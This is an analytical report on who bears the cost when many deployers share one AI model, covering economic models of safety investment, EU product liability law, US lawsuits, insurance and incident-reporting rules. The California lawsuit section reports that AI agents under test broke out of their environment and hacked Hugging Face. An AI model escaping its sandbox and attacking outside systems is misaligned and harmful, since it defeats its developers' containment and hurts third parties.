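Holding the vendor liable for losses works poorly because the vendor can reduce its payouts by raising the price and selling to fewer people. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's short summary of the research, concludes that this kind of liability mostly lowers welfare, even when the vendor invests more in security.

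When a provider changes a hosted AI model, deployers have to test it again. This cost is similar to that of installing software patches, which users of hosted models don't have to do. For the discharge letters, one round of tests took 250 hours. Making providers pay part of that cost would encourage deployers to test properly, though it could also make providers slower to correct small errors.

### A weak rule for the specialist

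*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The provider brings the model to safety level P, and the specialist raises it to a final level S. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue in proportions they agree on beforehand. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement.

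In the simplest case, with an equal split, their profits are

**provider: ½S − P²**

**specialist: ½S − (S − P)²**

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5.

Suppose the government requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this floor, but the provider can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The provider's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, the specialist barely breaks even, and safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues use the same floor in their example, but there the companies also renegotiate the split, which changes their profits and still leaves safety at 0.49.

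With an equal split, any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the provider stop investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to the floor. A floor of 0.49 therefore reduces safety only slightly, but a weaker floor in this range reduces it more.

| Rule | Provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
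| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some minimum safety requirement on the specialist will backfire. Only requirements below the level of safety that companies would provide without regulation can backfire, so a regulator that can't measure current safety may set one too low by accident.

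Rules for both companies can give each more profit than it would make without regulation, as in the last row of the table. They could not achieve this through a promise alone, because once the provider had reached a safety level of 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. A strict rule for the specialist alone also produces a safety level of 1, but the provider takes all the profit.

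### One provider and competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition. One provider serves several firms that sell similar products, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Only the firms pay for accidents. Both sides can reduce accidents by collecting more safety training data, and a firm's cost per unit sold is

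**a + b / (k + nʳ)ᵝ**

where k is the firm's own data, n is the provider's data, and b is the part of the cost that training can reduce. The exponent r is below 1 because the provider's data suit each firm's work less well than its own data do. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as data accumulate, and a is the cost that remains however much data there are.

Each firm aims for a certain total of useful data and collects whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the provider supplies more, the firms collect less, but total safety never falls.

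The provider may still invest less than is best for the industry. Suppose there are ten firms, each batch of data costs $1,000 to collect, and r is ½, so 25 of the provider's batches are worth five of a firm's own. The industry as a whole does best if the provider collects 25 batches, which cost $25,000 and save the ten firms $50,000 in total. But if the provider can recover only half of the firms' savings through its access fees, it just breaks even on 25 batches and makes the most profit by collecting about six.

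The firms would pay for more data as a group, but each negotiates its own fee. In this example the underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe, because every firm collects the missing data itself. The products do become less safe if the firms rely entirely on the provider for data.

The competing firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm that lowers its accident costs also takes sales from rivals. Tsoy expects much the same results with several providers, as long as switching between them is costly. Competition between providers then lowers their fees but not their investment in safety. Tsoy's model leaves out the pressure to release new AI models before rivals do.

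### How fees can undo liability

Making the provider pay for accidents may not change how much it invests in safety. Suppose a firm pays the provider a $5,000 fee and expects $1,000 in accident costs. If a new law makes the provider pay $600 of those costs, in Tsoy's model the fee rises to $5,600. The firm still pays $6,000 in total, the provider's profit is the same, and neither has a new reason to invest in safety.

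Liability for losses that neither company paid before, such as a patient's injury, is different because it adds a cost. If training can prevent most of those losses, investment rises. Otherwise, the liability works more like a tax, which shrinks the business and can reduce investment.

The result also depends on what the firms can observe. In an earlier example, 1,000 deployers together expected to lose $1 million a year from a fault that the provider could remove for $200,000. If the provider can capture only 10% of any benefit to its customers, repairing the fault where they can see it lets it raise its fees by only $100,000 in total, so the repair isn't worth making. Making the provider liable for the whole $1 million doesn't help. The deployers would know that the repair saves it $1 million in payouts and would negotiate their fees down by $900,000, leaving it the same $100,000 gain.

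If the deployers can't see the repair, or have already agreed on a fee, the provider keeps the full $1 million and has good reason to act. Liability therefore has the most effect where customers know least about safety. Bengio and colleagues noted that providers withhold much of what they know about their models' safety. Moving liability to the provider may therefore achieve more in practice than Tsoy's model suggests.

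### Why the backfiring disappears

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement never reduces safety, whether it applies to the provider or the firms. A requirement below what the firms already achieve changes nothing, and under a higher one the provider invests at least as much in safety as before. The main drawback is that a very strict requirement could lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market.

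Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain is enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before either invests, so the provider receives its agreed share however much work it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee. A firm with a lot of safety work left to do gains less from the foundation model, so it will pay less for it.

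Changing only this step removes the backfiring from Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the provider a fixed fee equal to half of the gain, negotiated after the provider has invested. The provider still adds 0.25, but the specialist now adds 0.5, so final safety is 0.75. If the provider responded to a floor of 0.7 by adding nothing, the specialist would have to spend 0.49 to earn 0.70, leaving 0.21 to share. With the provider's usual contribution, they share 0.5, so the provider is better off contributing.

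Actual contracts can resemble either economic model. A deployer that tests a finished AI model and then negotiates a price is close to Tsoy's firms. One that has signed a long contract covering future versions is closer to Laufer and colleagues' specialist, since the provider could cut back on safety without losing the fee. A regulator doesn't need to know which arrangement is more common if it sets requirements for both the provider and the deployer.

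### Correlated failure in the models

None of the four models was built to study many users failing at once, and each omits most of the reasons such failures harm others.

| Model | Losses rise faster than failures | Harmed third parties | Attackers choose targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunreuther and Heal | No, two failures cost a firm no more than one | Mentioned as a reason to regulate | No |
| August and Tunca | No, though each user's risk rises with the number of unpatched users | No | No |
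| Laufer and colleagues | No, safety only affects revenue and costs | No | No |
| Tsoy | No, every accident costs the same | Harm to consumers, in an extension | No |

None of the four models includes **losses that rise faster than the number of failures**. In the earlier repair-queue example, 1,000 failures cost about ten times as much if they happened at once rather than spread out. Tsoy's model would assign them the same cost either way, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Its finding that competing firms invest more than the industry would choose therefore does not show that they invest enough to prevent a shared failure. Laufer and colleagues' single measure of safety also cannot distinguish errors scattered among specialists from one error that affects them all.

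Harm to third parties matters most for the case against liability. August and Tunca count it as a loss when a liable vendor raises its price and some users go without the software. If that software also harms people who never bought it, fewer users may be an improvement. In Tsoy's extension, counting harm to consumers doesn't always justify more spending on safety, because safer products have lower costs and sell more, and wider use causes more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

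The advice to deployers would change if the models included attackers who choose their targets. In all four models, a firm that starts using a popular provider doesn't make an attack on that provider more profitable. The models therefore can't show whether too many firms use the same provider, even if they are right about how much each should spend on safety.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) fills part of this gap by modeling a population of AI agents built on one foundation model and an attacker who decides whom to attack. Under the same assumptions as the attacker's condition, a larger population is a more attractive target and has a higher minimum level of shared risk. Adding more agents on the same model can't reduce this risk, which the paper measures as the average loss in the worst cases. The paper is preliminary and gives only the views of Nagaraj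 and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that firms whose failures can spread to one another invest too little in prevention. The shortfall is proportional to a firm's systemic reach, meaning how far a failure that starts there can spread. Suppose a precaution saves a firm an expected $1,000 a year, and each failure it prevents would have cost four other firms the same amount each. The precaution is worth $5,000 a year to the five firms together, but the first firm will pay at most $1,000 a year for it.

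This result, like Kunreuther and Heal's, depends on contagion, so it applies better to agents that act on one another's output than to hospitals that merely rent the same model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size. The paper also does not separately count people outside the system, such as patients.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. This conclusion rests partly on their assumption that nobody can stop an irreversible action once an agent decides to take it. They accept that a compulsory delay or confirmation step would make it possible to stop the action, and they count such measures as prevention. For discharge letters, a doctor could be required to approve each dose, and no hospital would have to change its model. Limiting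 dependence would still help against attackers who look for the largest group of users, but the paper does not weigh that benefit against the harm of moving some users to a less accurate model.

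## Product liability for model errors

A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a model's error has no contract with the provider, but product liability law can still give the patient a claim against the maker of the defective product. In the EU, the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), written with software and AI in mind, replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed a one-day gap in the original text, under which neither law would have covered a product released on December 9.

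Today's AI models came out before that date, so the old law applies to them for now. But a substantial modification turns an existing product into a new one, even if it comes through a software update or an AI system's continued learning. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) therefore warns that an update may bring an older product under the new rules.

### Models as products and components

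The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the provider's data centre. Its explanatory notes list AI systems as an example of software and treat their developers as manufacturers.

When a firm builds a rented model into its software for writing discharge letters, the software is the product and the model is a component. If a defect in the model makes the software defective and injures a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the firm, the provider or both. If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or official representative in the EU. A deployer that substantially changes a model outside the provider's control counts as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not affect.

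The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A firm that builds an exempt model into its product is liable for the model's errors, but the model's author is not. It is less clear whether a free model from a commercial AI company qualifies for the exemption.

A provider might also argue that a wrong dose is information, which is not a product under the directive. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's highest court rejected a claim over a newspaper column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A patient could answer that the firm sold a program for writing discharge letters and the program worked unsafely. This argument is good for software that states doses but weaker for a chatbot that answers a general question.

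### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not protect a provider. But a patient harmed by a model's error cannot prove a defect merely by showing that the error occurred or that a newer model makes fewer errors. If a model gets one dose in 10,000 wrong and doctors get more wrong, a court might decide that the model is safe enough.

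The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient presents a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned. If the case is too complex for the patient to prove, the patient may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

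The disclosure rules cover only the parties to a lawsuit, so a patient who sues only the software firm may not be able to get the model provider's test results unless national law offers another way.

If firms share a model, later claims could be easier to prove. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If this applies to hosted models, one patient's successful claim could help patients of every firm that uses the same version. The provider could reply that each firm gives the model different instructions, and that some firms check doses before sending a letter.

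One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge of the time, whatever the company knew. This defence is weak for predictable errors because outsiders can find them by querying the model. A provider has a better defence if the fault lies in the design of the deployer's product, for example because the software firm let the model set doses unchecked. Manufacturers can also usually avoid liability for defects that arise after a sale, but not if the defects are in software they still control, as the provider of a hosted model does.

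An attacker's involvement does not reduce the liability of the company that makes an AI product. Suppose a coding assistant recommends a hallucinated package, and code that an attacker published under that name wipes a hobbyist's family photos. If the recommendation made the assistant defective, the company owes full compensation. It may owe less if the hobbyist was also careless, for example by ignoring a security update.

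### Who can claim after a shared error

Suppose a model sometimes writes milligrams when a doctor's notes give micrograms. Fifty software firms use it for discharge letters, and 300 patients take an overdose before anyone notices. The patients' damages average €100,000, or €30 million in total. Hospitals spend €40 million rechecking letters, and the software firms lose €20 million in refunds and cancelled contracts.

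| Victim | Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who took the overdose | Injury, medical bills, lost wages | Yes |
| Patient's health insurer | Cost of treatment | Yes, if it has taken over the patient's claim |
| Patient's family | Losses that follow from the injury | Only if national law allows it |
| Patient whose appointment the hospital cancelled to recheck letters | A day's wages | No, unless the delay caused an injury |
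| Hospital | Staff time | No |
| Software firm | Refunds, lost customers | No |

Only the patients' €30 million, a third of the total, falls under the directive, which compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property that the owner uses only for work, and any data used for work. If malware ruined a laptop that a freelance programmer used for both work and family photos, the programmer could claim for the laptop and the photos but not for clients' files.

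The directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. It does not cover leaks of private data either, though other laws may. Most losses from an outage are purely economic and therefore not covered. However, a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective, and the same might be true of one that becomes unsafe when it loses access to its model.

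### Contracts between provider and deployer

The hospitals and software firms must rely on their contracts to recover the other €60 million. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If each of the 50 firms paid the provider €50,000 in that period, they could recover at most €2.5 million of their €20 million loss, and less if the contract excludes lost profits, as CrowdStrike's does. The hospitals would have to claim from the software firms, which may also have capped their liability.

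These caps do not apply to the injured patients. Under the directive, neither a contract nor a national law may limit what a liable company owes them.

The companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A firm that has compensated a patient can seek the money from others who are liable, subject to national law. The directive allows the firm to waive this right if the maker of the software component is a small business, but it does not settle whether a large provider's cap on its liability has a similar effect. Suppose a software firm pays patients €600,000. If the provider's cap holds and limits recovery to €50,000, the firm bears the other €550,000, even though the error was in the model.

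An indemnity, in which one company promises to cover claims against another, can move the cost from provider to deployer or from deployer to provider. Patients will probably sue the richer company, so a provider has good reason to ask its deployers for an indemnity. The patients still get their money, but the provider then has less reason to correct the model.

### Differences between EU countries

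EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so patients in countries that miss the deadline will depend on the old national rules for a time. Courts there must interpret those rules in line with the directive where possible.

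The national laws will also differ. Finland will not accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden may also let patients prove less in complex cases, though the directive may not permit that. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns of forum shopping, in which claimants look for the country whose rules favour them most. A provider whose model injures people in many countries could face many of its lawsuits in the country with the strictest rules.

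### American law

In most of the United States, product liability covers physical injury and property damage but not pure economic loss, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. One reason for this limit is that a single mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. Losses spread this way when many businesses share a faulty model, so the limit excludes much of the cost of correlated failure.

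A victim can also sue for negligence by showing that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Researchers told four AI companies that their models invent package names, so those companies would struggle to argue that an attack using those names was unforeseeable. If no affordable fix existed, they could still argue that they took reasonable care. American courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence cases too.

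California is trying a different approach in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is close to calling the risk an externality.

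California's claims against OpenAI rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim over conduct that harms the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties but does not list damages for victims, so a victory could deter providers without compensating anyone they harmed. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case concerns a provider's own tests, so it will not settle who pays when a deployer's product fails, but it could clarify what a provider owes to people who never used its models.

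Florida's suit against OpenAI is closer to an ordinary product liability case. The state is suing for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, over harm linked to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It also seeks damages for its residents, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Because the suit alleges deaths and injuries, the limit on recovery for pure economic loss is less of an obstacle.

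Congress is considering several changes, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it also overrode state liability laws, victims could lose some claims while gaining others.

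The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as one of the two most comprehensive AI bills to date. The bill would also create civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The liability rule clearly covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but may not cover the overdoses, because in those cases the model was doing the task the software firm gave it and did it badly.

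### Provider or deployer

Economists often recommend making the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply liable for it. For a shared error, which party that is depends on how many deployers the error affects. Suppose the provider can correct the confusion between milligrams and micrograms for €2 million, while each software firm can add its own dose check for €100,000. Checks at all 50 firms would cost €5 million, so the provider should correct the model. If only ten firms used the model for doses, their checks would cost €1 million, less than the correction.

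Providers are also better able to notice a shared error, because they can receive complaints from many deployers, while each deployer may see only a few cases.

In The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against a bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws. Solowey thinks that a securities firm with compliance staff can prevent violations more cheaply than a provider that has to plan for every possible use. He also thinks victims and regulators would tend to pursue the provider because it is rich, even when someone else was directly responsible. His argument is strong when the harm depends on what one user does with a model, but weaker when the model makes the same error for everyone, since the provider can correct that error without knowing every use.

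Solowey also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for all their output. Less drastically, providers might raise prices or stop serving hospitals. If AI-written letters contain fewer errors than doctors' letters, patients are worse off when a hospital stops using AI to write them. Moving liability between provider and deployer may change little, because they can adjust their fees to offset the shift.

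Liability could also make it harder for new providers to enter the market. A large provider can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many customers, while a new one may not be able to afford them. If small providers leave, more deployers share the same model. But a small provider also has less to lose in a lawsuit, which could let it undercut a more careful rival.

### When damages exceed the provider's assets

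A company can't pay more than it has, and this weakens liability most when an error harms many people at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an error in a popular model injures 100,000 people, with damages of €100,000 each, or €10 billion in total. A precaution that halves that chance and costs €50 million a year is worth taking, because it prevents an expected €100 million in harm each year.

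If the provider has only €2 billion, however, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected €20 million a year. It will invest only if

**reduction in the chance of the error × the smaller of damages and assets > cost of the precaution.**

In this example, a provider with less than €5 billion has no financial reason to take the precaution.

If the injuries were independent, about 2,000 people would be injured every year and the provider would owe about €200 million, which it could pay in full. The precaution would save it €100 million a year. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but liability works only when the injuries are spread out.

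Victims would also be undercompensated, because when the shared error happens, the provider's €2 billion covers only €20,000 of each victim's €100,000 loss. Victims in the EU could claim the remaining €8 billion from the deployers, but if there were 50 deployers, they would owe an average of €160 million each, and many would go bankrupt too. The provider's bankruptcy could also leave all the model's other users without it, unless a buyer kept it running.

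Alphabet, Google's parent company, could afford to pay €10 billion, but a start-up could not. A large company might also reduce its potential losses by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, if courts allowed it.

### Caps, compulsory insurance and shared liability

The table shows how much the provider with €2 billion would save by taking the €50 million precaution under different rules.

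| Rule | Provider's expected saving a year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | €20 million | No |
| Legal cap of €500 million | €5 million | No |
| €5 billion of compulsory insurance, with a lower premium for safer models | €70 million | Yes |
| The same insurance, with a premium that ignores safety | €20 million | No |
| Deployers share liability | €20 million or less | No |

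A legal cap on liability would make a provider's risk easier to insure and might keep small providers in the market, but it would also reduce the incentive to prevent the largest failures. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect at no less than 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Under a cap near that minimum, the provider in the example could expect the precaution to save it less than €1 million a year. The new directive does not allow such caps.

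**Compulsory insurance** gives victims more money and can restore the incentive. In the third row, the precaution lowers the insurer's expected payout by €50 million and the provider's own expected loss by €20 million. The incentive returns only if the insurer can tell that the provider has taken the precaution and reduces the premium accordingly. Insurers willing to cover €5 billion of correlated losses would also be hard to find. The European Union's directive does not require insurance, but the European Commission must report on its availability by December 2030. Countries may also set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would encourage prevention only if riskier providers paid more into it.

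Shared liability, which the directive already imposes when both the product and its component are defective, adds the deployers' assets to those available to pay damages. If the 50 software firms have €20 million each, they can contribute another €1 billion, leaving €7 billion of the damages unpaid. More importantly, shared liability encourages deployers to check the model's work. If a dose check costs a firm €100,000 a year and halves its 2% chance of losing its €20 million, the firm saves an expected €200,000 and has good reason to pay for the check. The check would protect patients even if the provider never corrected the model.

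## Disclosure of flaws and of dependence

A software firm has no reason to add a dose check unless it knows that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, which it would learn from flaw disclosure. Dependency disclosure shows how many hospitals rely on the model, which is useful to know even before anyone finds a flaw. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in software, while DORA covers banks' and insurers' dependence on technology suppliers.

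### When to publish a flaw

Publishing a flaw presses the vendor to release a patch, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it usually releases the patch later than is best for society. The public body can make the vendor release it sooner by shortening the period of secrecy.

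Suppose a flaw costs users $10,000 a day while it is secret, because some attackers find it by themselves, and $100,000 a day once it is public. The losses stop when the vendor releases a patch. The vendor bears a tenth of them through lost business, and a patch that takes t days costs it $3.6 million divided by t. If the flaw stays secret, the vendor's total cost is

**3,600,000 / t + 1,000t,**

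which is lowest at 60 days. The table shows what happens under other rules.

| When the flaw becomes public | Patch released | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 60 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $660,000 |
| At once | Day 19 | $1,900,000 | $189,000 | $2,089,000 |
| After 10 days | Day 19 | $1,000,000 | $189,000 | $1,189,000 |
| After 19 days | Day 19 | $190,000 | $189,000 | $379,000 |
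| After 45 days | Day 45 | $450,000 | $80,000 | $530,000 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor work three times as fast but more than triples users' losses. A 19-day deadline makes the vendor work just as fast without exposing users, because the vendor finishes the patch just in time. The threat of publication is what speeds up the vendor, and the flaw is published unpatched only if that threat fails. A deadline that the vendor can't sensibly meet, such as ten days, is worse than secrecy.

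The evidence that publishing flaws speeds up patches is fairly good. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant, an average wait of 60 days would fall to about 24. Google's Project Zero, a team that normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This is weaker evidence because the trend has no comparison group.

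Patches can also help attackers. *Network Security*, another economic model, points out that announcing a flaw along with an update protects only the customers who install the update, while attackers can use the announcement to work out the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) saw signs of this in data on real attacks. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped, then gradually declined.

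A hosted model largely avoids this problem, since the provider's correction reaches every customer at once. But when several providers' models make the same error, a provider that corrects its own model and announces the error exposes users of the other models. For the 104 package names that five models all invented, a single deadline for all four providers would be safer than four separate announcements.

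Secrecy is also less useful when attackers can find the flaw easily. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes the attacker little effort. Predictable errors, such as invented package names, meet that condition.

When a model makes an error that no attacker can exploit, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug, there is little reason to delay publishing it. Publication lets deployers protect their users while the provider works on a correction, and it doesn't help anyone do harm.

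### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. These reporting duties started on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the technical requirements, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

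According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report follows within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform, and it goes to the cybersecurity response team in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold.

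These reports are not public. Under a separate European Commission regulation, the national team can delay sharing one with the other teams in exceptional cases, for example when the information is very sensitive and the manufacturer asks for a delay. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lets it restrict technical details to the customers concerned, and notes that a national team may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. These rules are a sensible answer to the trade-off in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, since the authorities learn of an attack within a day and other attackers may never learn the details.

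Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends on who sells the product around it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the Commission's final guidance from July 2026, which treats an app that a user installs as a product, but not software that the user only accesses remotely. A chatbot in a web browser is therefore normally outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, and that the Commission may still publish more on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act and DORA.

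Remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the processing or had it custom-built. If a programmer installs a coding assistant that calls a model made by the same company, the model seems to meet both tests. If a firm sells hospitals an installed program that calls a rented model, the model fails the second test, so the Act can cover a model in one product but not in another. The Commission's draft treats such a rented service like a third-party component, so the firm must assess its risks and reduce them within its own program.

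An invented package name plausibly counts as a flaw, because the Act's definition includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But the duty to report it begins only with active exploitation, which, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A model could therefore recommend a nonexistent package every day for a year without anyone having to report it. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this test with the American concept of known exploited flaws, which covers only a small fraction of published flaws.

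From December 2027, a stricter rule will bar manufacturers from putting products on the market with known exploitable flaws. In the Commission's draft, a flaw can count as known once a researcher has told the manufacturer about it. The warnings that Spracklen and colleagues sent to four AI companies might therefore have more legal weight if sent again in 2028. Manufacturers still decide, from their own risk assessment, whether a flaw is serious enough to hold back a product.

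A wrong dose falls outside these duties because nobody attacked the product and its security did not fail. This exclusion is deliberate because the Act is a cybersecurity law, but it leaves out the kind of error that would be safest to publish.

The rules for components leave a gap for shared models. Suppose 50 firms sell installed programs that call the same rented model, and an attacker exploits a flaw in the model through one firm's program. That firm must report the attack. The other 49 have no such duty, because a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell a component's maker about flaws in the component, though it is less clear that this applies to a hosted service. Even if the provider learns of the flaw, the Act does not require it to warn the other 49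 firms if it sells only remote access.

Deployers may not hear about changes to the model either. Under the Commission's draft, a major change to a hosted service does not make the product that uses it a new product, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat its formal assessment. The draft only encourages manufacturers to make sure their suppliers keep them informed, and suggests putting security guarantees into contracts. A small firm renting a model from a large provider may have little chance of negotiating such terms.

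### Reporting AI incidents

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, require reports of harm from AI whether or not there was an attack. The table compares them with the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline for the first report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | Flaws under attack, severe security incidents | 24 hours | September 2026 |
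| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the finished system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, most powerful models | Provider of the model | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
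| SB 53 | Developer of the model | A short list of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or as part of regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were postponed to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment also provides for limiting the Act's requirements where product laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission planned to publish guidance in 2026 on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

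The duty on model providers matters more for correlated failure, because they are better placed to notice a shared error. The Act presumes a model is powerful enough for this duty to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Three hundred overdoses caused by one model's error would clearly qualify, but the provider would have to find out about them first.

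SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, and a much narrower list of incidents. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from one of a few specified dangers, such as help with making weapons, a crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping its developer's control. Three hundred overdoses caused by confusing milligrams with micrograms would not count, even though they are six times the threshold for injuries, and neither would an ordinary outage. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

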